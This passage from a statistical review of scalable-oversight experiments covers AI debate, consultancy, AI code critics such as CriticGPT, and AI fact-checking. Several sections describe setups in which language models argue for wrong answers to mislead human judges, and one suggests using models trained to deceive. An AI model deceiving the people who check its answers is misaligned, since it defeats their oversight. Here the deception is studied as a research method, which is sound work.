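variance with five transcripts = (0.040 + 0.0875)/5 = 0.0255

| Judges | Transcripts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 |

Five judges who share a transcript provide as much information about debate on this question as 2.2 judges with separate transcripts. Even an unlimited number of judges sharing one transcript would provide less information than four judges with separate transcripts, because they would only establish how good that one debate was. In an experiment with 47 such questions and five judges for each, the standard error of the average would be 3.5 points if the judges for each question shared a transcript and 2.3 points if each judge had a separate one.

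Because AI debaters can write transcripts at little cost, Khan and colleagues could generate a new one for every judgment, even in the static arms. A transcript that happened to be poor would therefore affect only one judgment.

### What each design can estimate

How much an experimenter can learn about transcript variance depends on how many transcripts each case has and how many judges read each transcript.

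| Design | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript per case, several judges | Disagreement among judges of the same text | Case and transcript |
| Several transcripts per case, one judge each | Case | Transcript and the judge's own noise |
| Several transcripts per case, several judges each | Case, transcript and judges' noise | |
| Live interaction | Case | Transcript and the judge who helped create it |

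With one transcript per case, the ordinary MRMC analysis still gives a sound standard error if it treats cases as random. Each new case comes with a new transcript, so the transcript variance is part of the arm-by-case interaction. Anyone deciding whether to run each debate twice needs to know whether poor results came from hard questions or unlucky debates, and this analysis cannot show that. An analyst who treats the cases as fixed also treats the transcripts as fixed, perhaps without noticing.

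*This House Debates AI*, by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, reports 100 debates in which a language model debated against 20 experienced human debaters, with five raters for each debate. The five ratings show how much people disagree about the same debate, but not how a rematch on the same motion would have gone.

To estimate transcript variance separately, an experimenter needs at least some questions with two or more transcripts, each read by two or more judges. If judges who read the same transcript agree more often than judges who read different transcripts about the same question, the excess agreement measures the transcript variance.

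That comparison is not possible with the experiment by Khan and colleagues, but its voting results contain a hint. When they combined up to six judgments on a question and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A simple majority of five fully independent judgments, each 88% accurate, would be right about 99% of the time. Most errors therefore did not recur when another judge saw another debate on the same question. Khan and colleagues do not establish whether voting corrected mistakes by judges or by honest debaters.

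The distinction matters in practice when judges vote. In the invented example above, a majority of five judges would be right 97% of the time if each read a separate transcript, but only 88% of the time if they all read the same one, because several of them are misled at once when the debate lacks the decisive quote.

Transcript variance is harder to measure when the judge interacts live with the debaters. A judge who asks good questions gets a more useful transcript, so part of the apparent variance is due to the judge's own skill. The same judge also cannot repeat a question without being influenced by the first attempt. Other people could read the finished transcript, which would help separate skill at asking from skill at reading, but those readers might have wanted to ask different questions.

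### Best-of-n selection

In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, which could not see the story, compared each version with a dummy reply that only asserted the opposite answer. Judges saw only the version that this copy rated most convincing, a method called best-of-n selection (here, n = 16). A three-round debate contains six arguments, so each debate that judges saw took at least 96 attempts to produce.

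Selection changes the population of transcripts from everything the model might write to everything the selector might choose. In the invented example, suppose the honest debater writes two versions and the selector always prefers one with the decisive quote. The quote is then missing from 4% of debates instead of 20%. Accuracy rises from 85% to 93%, and the transcript variance falls from 0.040 to about 0.010. However, if the model never finds the quote on some questions, more attempts won't help, and that difference between cases remains.

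A real selector chooses arguments for persuasiveness rather than correctness, on the dishonest side as well as the honest one. Khan and colleagues found a wider spread of ratings among the 16 versions when the debater was defending the wrong answer, so the dishonest side had more weak arguments to discard. With AI judges, selection lowered accuracy in consultancy and raised it in debate. Best-of-n therefore changes the arms and can widen the gap between them, though debate also beat consultancy in an early experiment with human judges and no selection.

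The choice of selector also matters. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues replaced it with an earlier version of GPT-4 that had not been trained as an assistant. Measuring transcript variance requires rerunning the full selection process for each new transcript, with the same selector and the same n. Showing judges some of the 15 discarded versions instead would measure the variance of a different, weaker debater.

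## Debates before judges who already hold a belief

The judges in the story experiments knew nothing about a question until they read the arguments, but someone who checks an AI system's answer on a public controversy usually has an opinion already. Two experiments tested debate and consultancy on judges with prior opinions. A few dozen people judged many claims each in one experiment, and several hundred people judged one claim each in the other. Both experiments asked for an answer before and after the arguments, so they show who changed their mind and in which direction.

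### The same judges, many claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The skeptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The language model GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, who could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

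Each arm had 448 sessions, an average of 6.6 per judge in consultancy and 8.8 in debate.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Gap in final accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points | < 0.01 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% | 15 points | < 0.01 |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 5 points | 0.2 |

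Debate seems to help mainstream judges much more than skeptical ones, but a small p-value in one group and a large one in the other do not show that. Rahman and colleagues tested the difference between the groups with a logistic model:

log odds of a correct judgment = average + belief + arm + belief-by-arm + experience with AI + judge

Judge is a random effect, and the other terms are fixed effects. The belief-by-arm interaction has an odds ratio of 1.55 (95% interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13), so the benefit may or may not depend on belief.

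The model has no term for the claim, though each claim appeared almost four times per arm on average, and no term for differences in how much judges with the same belief gain from debate. Neither omission is likely to overturn the overall result. If sessions were independent, the ten-point gap would have a standard error of 3.2 points, and it would stay significant even if the true variance were 2.6 times as large. Correlations of 0.05 between sessions with the same judge and between sessions on the same claim would raise the variance by only about half.

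A bigger problem is that all the consultancies came before the debates. Rahman and colleagues picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate arm therefore had more practiced and probably better judges. If the 17 people left out had been right in only half of their consultancies, the other 51 would have averaged about 63%, and the gap would shrink from ten points to about seven. Comparing the two arms for the same 51 people would remove the selection effect, but not the effect of practice.

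The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10% across the two subjects, which suggests a smaller benefit for climate claims.

### One claim per judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues avoided practice effects by giving each of their 507 participants a single debate or consultancy. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes.

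Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it merely funded research and gave up. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they answered the specific question again. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments.

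| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 |

Carro and colleagues tested each arm with McNemar's test, which uses only the people who switched and compares how many switched in each direction. After correction for the number of tests, p was 0.028 for debate and 1.0 for consultancy.

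The debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, which by itself made improvement more likely. Of the 92 people, 54 began with the wrong answer, so if people switched at random, 59% of the switches would go from wrong to right. The actual share was 83% (19 of 23). The standard test compares that share with 50% and gives an exact p-value of 0.003 before correction. Comparing it with 59% instead raises the p-value to about 0.03, which is still evidence that debate helped, but weaker evidence.

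### Comparing the arms directly

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, but their two p-values each compare an arm with its own starting point, not with the other arm. Accuracy rose by 16 points with debate (95% interval roughly 7 to 26) and changed by -2.5 points with consultancy (roughly -17 to 12). These intervals overlap, so both arms may have improved accuracy by about ten points. To find out whether debate is better, an analyst has to estimate the difference between the arms and its standard error.

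The published counts are enough to do so in at least three ways. The calculations below treat the 172 people as independent.

| Measure | Debate minus consultancy (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 | 7.6 | -6 to 24 | 0.24 |
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 | 8.8 | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for the first answer | 12.4 | 7.2 | -2 to 27 | 0.09 |

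Comparing final accuracy makes no adjustment for the debate group starting ten points lower. Comparing the change in accuracy adds all ten points to debate's result, which is too large an adjustment. First answers were partly guesses, so they predict final answers only weakly, with a correlation of 0.54 in debate and 0.15 in consultancy. If the two arms were equally good, a group that started ten points behind would be expected to finish only about four points behind. The third row comes from a regression of the final answer on the arm and the first answer, which adds back those four points.

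Subtracting first answers can also add noise. If the first and final answers have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the change is 2(1 - ρ) times the variance of the final answer, so the change is more precise only if ρ is above one half. The regression avoids this problem because it uses the first answer only to the extent that it predicts the final one.

If the lower start was due to chance, the adjusted estimate is the best of the three. It favors debate but does not rule out a difference of zero. Chance is plausible, since a ten-point gap between groups of this size has a p-value of about 0.19. But the paper describes random assignment of people to subtopics, not to arms, and average pay was £11.48 an hour in the consultancy experiment and £16.93 in the debate experiment. The groups may have differed in ways that the first answer does not capture.

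Carro and colleagues say they compare protocols using Fisher's exact test on final answers and a Mann-Whitney test on each person's change. In their results section, they use Fisher's test to compare two versions of debate, but for debate and consultancy they rely on separate before-and-after tests. On the published counts for debate and consultancy, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.3 and the Mann-Whitney test gives about 0.04. The Mann-Whitney result would probably not remain significant after the correction for multiple tests.

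In the COVID-19 study, the choice of measure matters much less because the two arms started within two points of each other. The gap between them is 10.0 points in final accuracy, 8.3 in change in accuracy, and 9.5 with adjustment.

### Who changed their minds

The published percentages also make it possible to separate judges who started with the right answer from those who started with the wrong one.

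| | Started right, stayed right | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 240 of 283 (85%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 190 of 275 (69%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Ten topics, debate | 34 of 38 (89%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Ten topics, consultancy | 23 of 41 (56%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges than consultancy did in either study. Its advantage came from keeping more of the initially correct judges from changing their minds. This fits the mechanism that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues proposed for experiments where the story is hidden from the judge, in which a dishonest debater, unlike a dishonest consultant, faces an opponent who can respond.

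The pattern also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. With half of each, they averaged 60%. If judges trusted the consultant equally regardless of how often it was right, consultancy would match the 70% accuracy of debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. The experiments are therefore better evidence about protection against an unreliable adviser than about the usefulness of a mostly reliable one.

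Consultancy also made judges overconfident. In the ten-topic study, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 in consultancy, while their accuracy fell slightly. In debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too. Rahman and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, for which lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

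### What one judgment per person buys and costs

By the time they reached the debates, the COVID-19 judges had each spent about seven sessions with a consultant who was wrong half the time. They may have learned to ask better questions or to distrust everything. A person who judges only once brings no such habits from earlier sessions. A washout period would help judges forget particular claims, but it probably wouldn't undo these habits.

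The analysis is also simpler because it needs terms for the cases but not for the judges. The design suits short online tasks, where a new participant costs little more than another session with a previous participant.

Because each person works in only one arm, the main loss is information about who benefits: the arm-by-reader interaction can't be separated from the rest of the noise. Knowing each person's first answer doesn't solve this. If someone switches from wrong to right, the cause may be the person, the claim, the debate or a second guess, and we can't tell which from one switch.

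An experimenter can still compare types of people. Carro and colleagues found that judges with low initial confidence gained about four to five points more from debate than confident judges, but none of the tests came close to significance (all p above 0.15). Even a firm result would describe only the average for each type, not how much individuals within a type differ. The COVID-19 study could estimate that variation because 51 people worked in both arms, but its model leaves out the term for it.

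The second drawback is that the study needs more people, because differences in skill between the groups don't cancel out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in final accuracy from 50% to 60%, a study needs nearly 400 people per arm. With arms of 92 and 80 people, the chance is about one in four.

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues also grouped participants who had read the same debate. They formed 72 groups of three from 216 people, drawn from the debate experiment and two others in which people went on to discuss the debate, and counted each group's answers as votes. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028), the highest final accuracy of any protocol. With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

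Many of the same people produced the earlier results, so these do not independently confirm that debate works. They also do not establish that voting beats a single judge. Across the three experiments, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the study found. The extra three percentage points from weighting amount to two groups out of 72.

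### A hundred subtopics in ten topics

The dataset's 100 subtopics are not independent cases. Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements in each topic to follow from a single false general belief, and told the debaters to argue in line with the general position. A debater who establishes that the Concorde carried passengers has nearly settled every question that depends on whether supersonic aircraft exist. If debate works well on one subtopic, it will probably work well on the other nine in the same topic.

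The right model has two levels of cases:

judgment = mean + arm + topic + arm-by-topic + subtopic (within topic) + arm-by-subtopic + remaining noise

A topic's general difficulty cancels if both arms cover the topics equally, as they roughly did here, but differences between topics in the benefit of debate (the arm-by-topic interaction) remain. Suppose that benefit has a standard deviation of 15 points across topics. This variation would contribute 15/√100 = 1.5 points to the standard error with 100 unrelated topics, but 15/√10 = 4.7 points with ten, and adding subtopics or people would not reduce it. With ten topics, a test that generalizes to new topics would have only nine degrees of freedom and would detect a true advantage of ten points a little less than half the time, even with unlimited participants.

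Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed 200 people, or 20 in each combination of five protocols and two belief groups. That calculation treats people as the only source of random variation, so it cannot include the minimum set by the topics. It also assumes a "medium" effect, which is larger than the word suggests. For right-or-wrong answers, the accuracy gap between the two belief groups would have to vary across protocols with a standard deviation of about 25 points. Detecting a smaller interaction would require many more people.

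How much the topics matter in practice is uncertain. In another of the experiments, 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic in the same topic. Carro and colleagues resampled whole topics to calculate an interval for participants' final accuracy, and got 49% to 67%. Treating participants as independent gives 48% to 69%, so there is no sign of strong clustering by topic. But ten topics are too few to measure clustering well, and the difference in changes between arms (p = 0.03) would lose significance with only about 19% more variance. With eight or nine people per topic in each arm, a correlation of 0.03 within topics would be enough to add that much variance, if it came from the arm-by-topic interaction.

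The same experiment also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Final accuracy on those questions was 58.4%, against 57.6% for people who answered about the subtopic they had read about. Carro and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the benefit does carry over. But the interval for the difference runs from -15 to 13 points, so much of the benefit could have been lost, and 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing.

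The COVID-19 study has 121 claims, but they all belong to one controversy. It can support a conclusion about new COVID-19 claims, but its sample size for controversies in general is one, or two if the climate claims are included.

### Belief as a fixed group or as part of reader variance

Belief can enter the analysis in two ways, depending on the population the experimenter has in mind. If the aim is to learn how debate works for mainstream and for skeptical judges, belief is a fixed factor with two levels, or strata, and judges are a random factor within each stratum. Belief should never be a random factor with two levels, because nobody drew the two groups from a larger population of belief groups, and two levels are too few to estimate a variance.

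With fixed strata, the overall result is a weighted average of the results for each stratum, and the weights should match the people who will do the judging. The COVID-19 study chose to recruit equal numbers of mainstream and skeptical judges, regardless of how common each view is among the public. Its estimates imply that debate's advantage would be about 13 points if 80% of future judges had mainstream views, and about seven points if 20% did.

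Weighting can also correct an accidental imbalance. In the ten-topic study, 60% of the people in consultancy started with the correct general belief, compared with 51% in debate. Giving the two belief groups equal weight in both arms raises the gap in final accuracy from 8.9 to 11.0 points. Carro and colleagues sometimes balanced the groups by randomly deleting responses from the larger one, but weighting does this without discarding data.

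If an experimenter instead draws judges from the workforce that will do the job, without selecting them by belief, then belief is one of many reasons some judges gain more than others, and its effect belongs in the arm-by-reader interaction. Two equal-sized groups with benefits of 15 and 5 points contribute a standard deviation of about five points to that interaction. On its own, this variation produces a standard error of only about 0.6 points with 68 judges, but 2.2 points with five, and all five might happen to share the same view.

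Judges' beliefs may explain little of the difference in their judgments. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o each human judge's demographic details and COVID-19 opinions and had it judge the same debates. It agreed with the human 66% of the time, compared with 68% when it had no personal details. An analysis that groups judges by belief therefore still needs a random term for the individual judge.

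In the ten-topic study, a judge's belief depends on the topic. Someone may know that supersonic aircraft exist and still think that nobody has photographed a black hole. If each person had judged all ten topics, most would probably have been in one belief group for some topics and in the other for the rest. Belief would then vary within readers, and the analyst should record it separately for each combination of reader and topic.

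## Finding bugs with AI critics

Judges in the debate experiments chose between two answers. Reviewing code or a summary is more open-ended, because the work may contain several mistakes or none, and reviewers aren't told where to look. OpenAI published two experiments with AI critics for such tasks in 2022 and 2024, using models that are now long out of date.

### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticize summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Paid labelers listed every flaw they could find. In the assisted arm, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit.

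Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw that was hard to spot. Six labelers worked on each question, one for each combination of summary and arm, and none had seen the text before. Each summary therefore appeared in both arms, but with different labelers.

Assisted labelers listed about 50% more flaws. Some of these could have been false critiques that the labelers accepted too readily, so the writers of the misleading summaries checked the results. Assisted labelers wrote 0.96 valid critiques per summary, compared with 0.62 for unassisted labelers. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without, a difference of 18 percentage points (rough 95% interval 4 to 32). The interval treats the two arms as independent, and the published error bars it comes from may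 not account for differences among labelers.

The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed (71% with assistance, 73% without). As the total number of critiques rose, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to quote suspicious passages in code and explain what was wrong. The cases were short answers from ChatGPT, mostly in Python. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who took about 50 minutes per case and could run the code.

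Half of the evaluation used bugs that contractors inserted. They checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtle, though not typical of the errors models make. The other half used natural bugs that a contractor had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers. These were less severe and easier to find.

Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique caught the known bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it included trivial complaints or false problems, and how good it was overall. On inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more than the human reviewers, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. The table gives overall preferences on natural bugs, with the 69% intervals reported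 by McAleese and colleagues widened to 95%.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Preferred | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a contractor alone | 62.8% | 58% to 67% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT over a contractor alone | 60.4% | 56% to 65% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 57% to 69% |

These results depend on which programs were sampled, who wrote the critiques and who rated them. McAleese and colleagues do not say whether their intervals account for variation in all three. The advantage of assisted contractors over unassisted ones would remain significant even if the true variance were about five times the estimate, so clustering is unlikely to explain it. A bigger limitation is that the table measures preference, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that preference depends partly on style.

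Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also raised more false problems. To control this balance, the researchers generated 28 critiques for each case and used a scoring model, with an adjustable bonus for length, to pick the best. They don't know which balance is best for training. Contractors working alone raised the fewest false problems, CriticGPT raised more, and assisted contractors fell in between. Assisted contractors missed fewer serious problems than unassisted ones, but no fewer than CriticGPT alone, so the humans helped mainly by removing false problems. Raters agreed less about trivial complaints than about whether a critique included a known bug, which makes the harm from extra claims harder to measure.

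One smaller experiment directly tested whether critiques improve people's decisions. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed the tests, without running the code. Critiques from an early model gave no significant benefit. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic could not spot the bugs, because they sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique for each solution.

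### Developers who start from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers write 72 reviews of small programs containing 48 planted issues. In one arm, developers worked unaided. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, and in the third, from a review that listed every planted issue and was supposedly written by an AI. Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each in a different arm, and all arms covered the same programs equally often.

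Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues (11.8 on average, against 7.7 unaided), but the extra ones tended to be minor. The median share of planted issues they found was 50% with or without the review, even though ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of them on average. Developers given a review mostly looked at the places ChatGPT had flagged and found few planted issues that it had missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the developer has finished, which resembles sequential reading in radiology.

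The finding of no benefit is imprecise. In their regression, the estimated odds of finding a planted issue were the same with ChatGPT's review as without it (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval about 0.50 to 1.98). If unaided developers find half the issues, assisted ones could find anywhere from a third to two thirds. The interval is probably too narrow, because the regression has a term for each program but none for each developer, and it treats issues in the same review as independent.

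More recent experiments have studied when reviewers trust a suggestion. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) had 385 participants accept or reject a proposed revision. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, and labeling a revision as coming from a human or an AI made no clear difference. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues gave 34 participants AI recommendations on nine code changes. Participants agreed with the AI most often (89% of the time) when it gave review comments without detailed explanations. Neither experiment had an unassisted arm, and high agreement with the AI doesn't mean that participants were accurate.

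Companies have started using AI critics without waiting for better evidence. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that an AI model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Trębacz presents this as scalable oversight. If it is, it is an exception to the finding in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that no leading lab has a documented case of scalable oversight in production. But positive reactions don't establish that developers caught more bugs, and Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much.

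### Why right-or-wrong scoring does not fit

Suppose a file has two bugs. One reviewer flags both, another flags one bug and ten harmless lines, and a third flags only a harmless line. If they are scored only on whether they call the file buggy, all three are right. Counting the bugs they find separates the third from the others, but a reviewer who flags every line would get a perfect score.

Radiologists have the same problem when they search a scan for an unknown number of tumors. In a free-response study, they mark each suspicious place and rate their confidence in it. The traditional summary is the free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve, which plots the share of tumors found against the number of false marks per image as the confidence threshold falls.

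In *Effect of reconstruction methods and x-ray tube current–time product on nodule detection*, Thompson, Chakraborty and colleagues (2016) used the approach with scans of a model human chest. Half of the 68 images in each condition contained one to three artificial nodules. Eleven readers clicked on the center of each suspected nodule and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. A click within 20 pixels of a nodule counted as a hit.

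They summarized each reader's marks with a figure of merit called JAFROC (jackknife alternative FROC), the probability that a reader rates a nodule higher than anything on a normal image. In terms of code, the calculation is:

1. For each clean file, take the reviewer's highest-rated flag.
2. For each bug, find the share of clean files whose highest flag has a lower rating than the flag on the bug. Ties count as half, and no flag ranks below any flag.
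3. Average over the bugs in each buggy file, then over the buggy files.

Because of the averaging within files, a file with seven bugs counts no more than a file with one.

### A file with two bugs and three flags

Suppose a reviewer flags both bugs in a file, with confidence 9 for bug A and 4 for bug B, and also flags a harmless line with confidence 6. The study includes four clean files, on which the reviewer's highest confidence ratings are 7, 5, 2 and none. Bug A is rated above all four clean files, so it scores 1. Bug B is rated above only the last two, so it scores 0.5. The figure of merit is the average, 0.75.

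The false flag in the buggy file doesn't affect the score because this version counts false flags only on clean files. The table compares the result with two other possibilities.

| | Bug A | Bug B | Highest flags on clean files | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 9 | no flag | 7, 5, 2, none | 0.56 |
| With a careful critic | 9 | 4 | 7, 5, 2, none | 0.75 |
| With a critic that raises many false problems | 9 | 4 | 7, 6, 6, 6 | 0.50 |

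In the last row, the critic helps the reviewer find bug B but also leads them to think three clean files have problems, so the score falls below the unassisted one. A reviewer who flags nothing gets 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, while one who finds no bugs and flags every clean file gets 0.

### From flags to a comparison of arms

Each reviewer now has one figure of merit in each arm, which replaces the AUC in the Obuchowski-Rockette model. The analyst again estimates the covariances with the jackknife, but leaves out one file at a time instead of one patient. In the example with a score of 0.75, leaving out the clean file with the flag rated 7 raises the score to 0.83, and leaving out the file with no flags lowers it to 0.67. The rest of the analysis is unchanged.

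The analyst has to leave out whole files, because bugs in the same file are not independent. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) had this problem in its comparison of AI code reviewers on eight cases. A two-pass reviewer found a planted defect in 22 of 24 checks, and a single-pass reviewer did so in 14. The p-value was 0.017 when the checks were treated as independent, but 0.0625 after a correction for the eight cases.

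Thompson and colleagues treated their images as fixed because all of them came from one model chest. Someone who wants to know whether a critic will help with new code needs to treat the files as random.

To use this method, a code study has to record a location and a confidence rating for every flag and include clean files. Tufano and colleagues recorded which lines each comment referred to but collected only one confidence rating per review, and all their programs had planted issues. CriticGPT's comments quote the code they refer to, but both main test sets contained only code with known bugs.

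A study needs more than one clean file, meaning one without planted bugs. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), an experiment on bias in code review, every participant reviewed the same four pieces of code, only one of which was clean. A figure of merit based on that file would depend entirely on how reviewers responded to it, and the analyst could not leave it out to estimate the uncertainty because no clean files would remain. In addition, an AI wrote the clean file for the experiment, while the other three came from earlier studies, so reviewers might have treated it differently for reasons unrelated to bugs.

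### Bugs that nobody listed

Thompson and colleagues knew where every nodule was because someone had inserted each one. Real code comes with no complete list of its bugs, and planting bugs in it doesn't rule out others. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested. It also raised many issues they had not mentioned, and about 40% of those were meaningful.

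Scoring every unlisted issue as false could therefore penalize the assisted arm for finding real bugs. If the flag rated 7 on a supposedly clean file in the example above points to a real bug, moving that file to the buggy group raises the figure of merit from 0.75 to 0.92.

Experts could check every flag without knowing which arm it came from, but they may disagree. When two experienced developers rated the severity of issues for Tufano and colleagues, their weighted kappa was only 0.315, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether programmers adopt a suggestion is a poor substitute for an expert's verdict. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers', but a team can ignore a correct suggestion or adopt a bad one.

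Software researchers also estimate the number of undiscovered bugs with capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment that compared three versions of it with eight reviewers. In the simplest version, if one reviewer finds ten bugs, another finds eight, and four bugs are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they found 14, so about six remain.

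The estimate assumes that the reviewers search independently and that all bugs are equally easy to find. A shared AI critic undermines the first assumption. If it leads both reviewers to the same places and they have seven bugs in common instead of four, the estimated total drops to about 11, which is the number they have already found. The code would seem to have almost no bugs left, though it could have just as many as before.

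### Bugs in several places

A bug may not have a single location comparable to a nodule's center. It may come from two functions that make conflicting assumptions, where a programmer could fix either one, or from a missing security check, which isn't on any line. McAleese and colleagues note that complex bugs can be spread across a program and that they did not study such cases.

An experimenter can list all the acceptable locations for each bug in advance and count the bug once, using the highest-rated flag on any of them. This handles the conflicting functions, but a generous list gives credit for flags that land on a bug by chance, especially to reviewers who flag long passages. Requiring a short explanation with each flag would help, since a reviewer can mark the right line for the wrong reason. Someone would then have to judge the explanations, preferably without knowing which arm they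 came from. A strict rule about location could favor the assisted arm if the critic quotes exact lines and unaided reviewers describe the same problem more loosely.

### Non-programmers judging code

Asking what a program returns avoids these difficulties because the question has one right answer, which a computer can check. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people with no programming experience saw a function, an input and two possible outputs. The researchers wanted to test debate with judges who lacked expertise, whereas the story experiments had only withheld a text from the judges.

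Five people who had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues served as judges. In each pilot, they all judged the same four questions, two as debates and two as consultancies, and could search the web.

| | Debaters and consultants | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Harder questions | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

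Consultancy was 15 points ahead of debate across the two pilots, but with 20 judgments per arm, the 95% interval runs from about 35 points in favor of consultancy to 5 points in favor of debate, even if the judgments are treated as independent. They were not independent, since both errors in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function. That function resembles one that converts numbers to another base. A correct conversion would divide and return 22 for the given input, but this function subtracts and returns 222.

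The researchers do not regard the result as evidence against debate. They had included consultancy partly to check that an AI could mislead the judges, and it rarely did. GPT-4-Turbo's arguments were vague. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when its instructions implied deception, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. It refused less often on harder questions, but the models defending the right answer made more mistakes on them. The judges seldom used the search tool, and at least one worked through a function step by step without needing to trust any model's claims.

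The second pilot was a weak test of deception because it had only ten consultancies, and apparently only two of them had a dishonest consultant. That split is implied by the average probability judges gave the correct answer, which was 65.6% when the consultant was honest, 87.5% when it was dishonest and 70% overall.

The researchers dropped the project in this form. They suggest that future experiments use models that haven't been trained against deception, or models trained to mislead. An experimenter could first run a pilot with only dishonest consultants, and move on to debates once the consultants fool judges often enough for an opponent to make a difference.

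## Fact-checking with an AI assistant at Google DeepMind

Checking one sentence for accuracy is a narrower task than searching a file for bugs, and each judgment is either right or wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of help from an AI fact-checker make people better at this task.

The cases were 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was the reference answer. The AI fact-checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share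 of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

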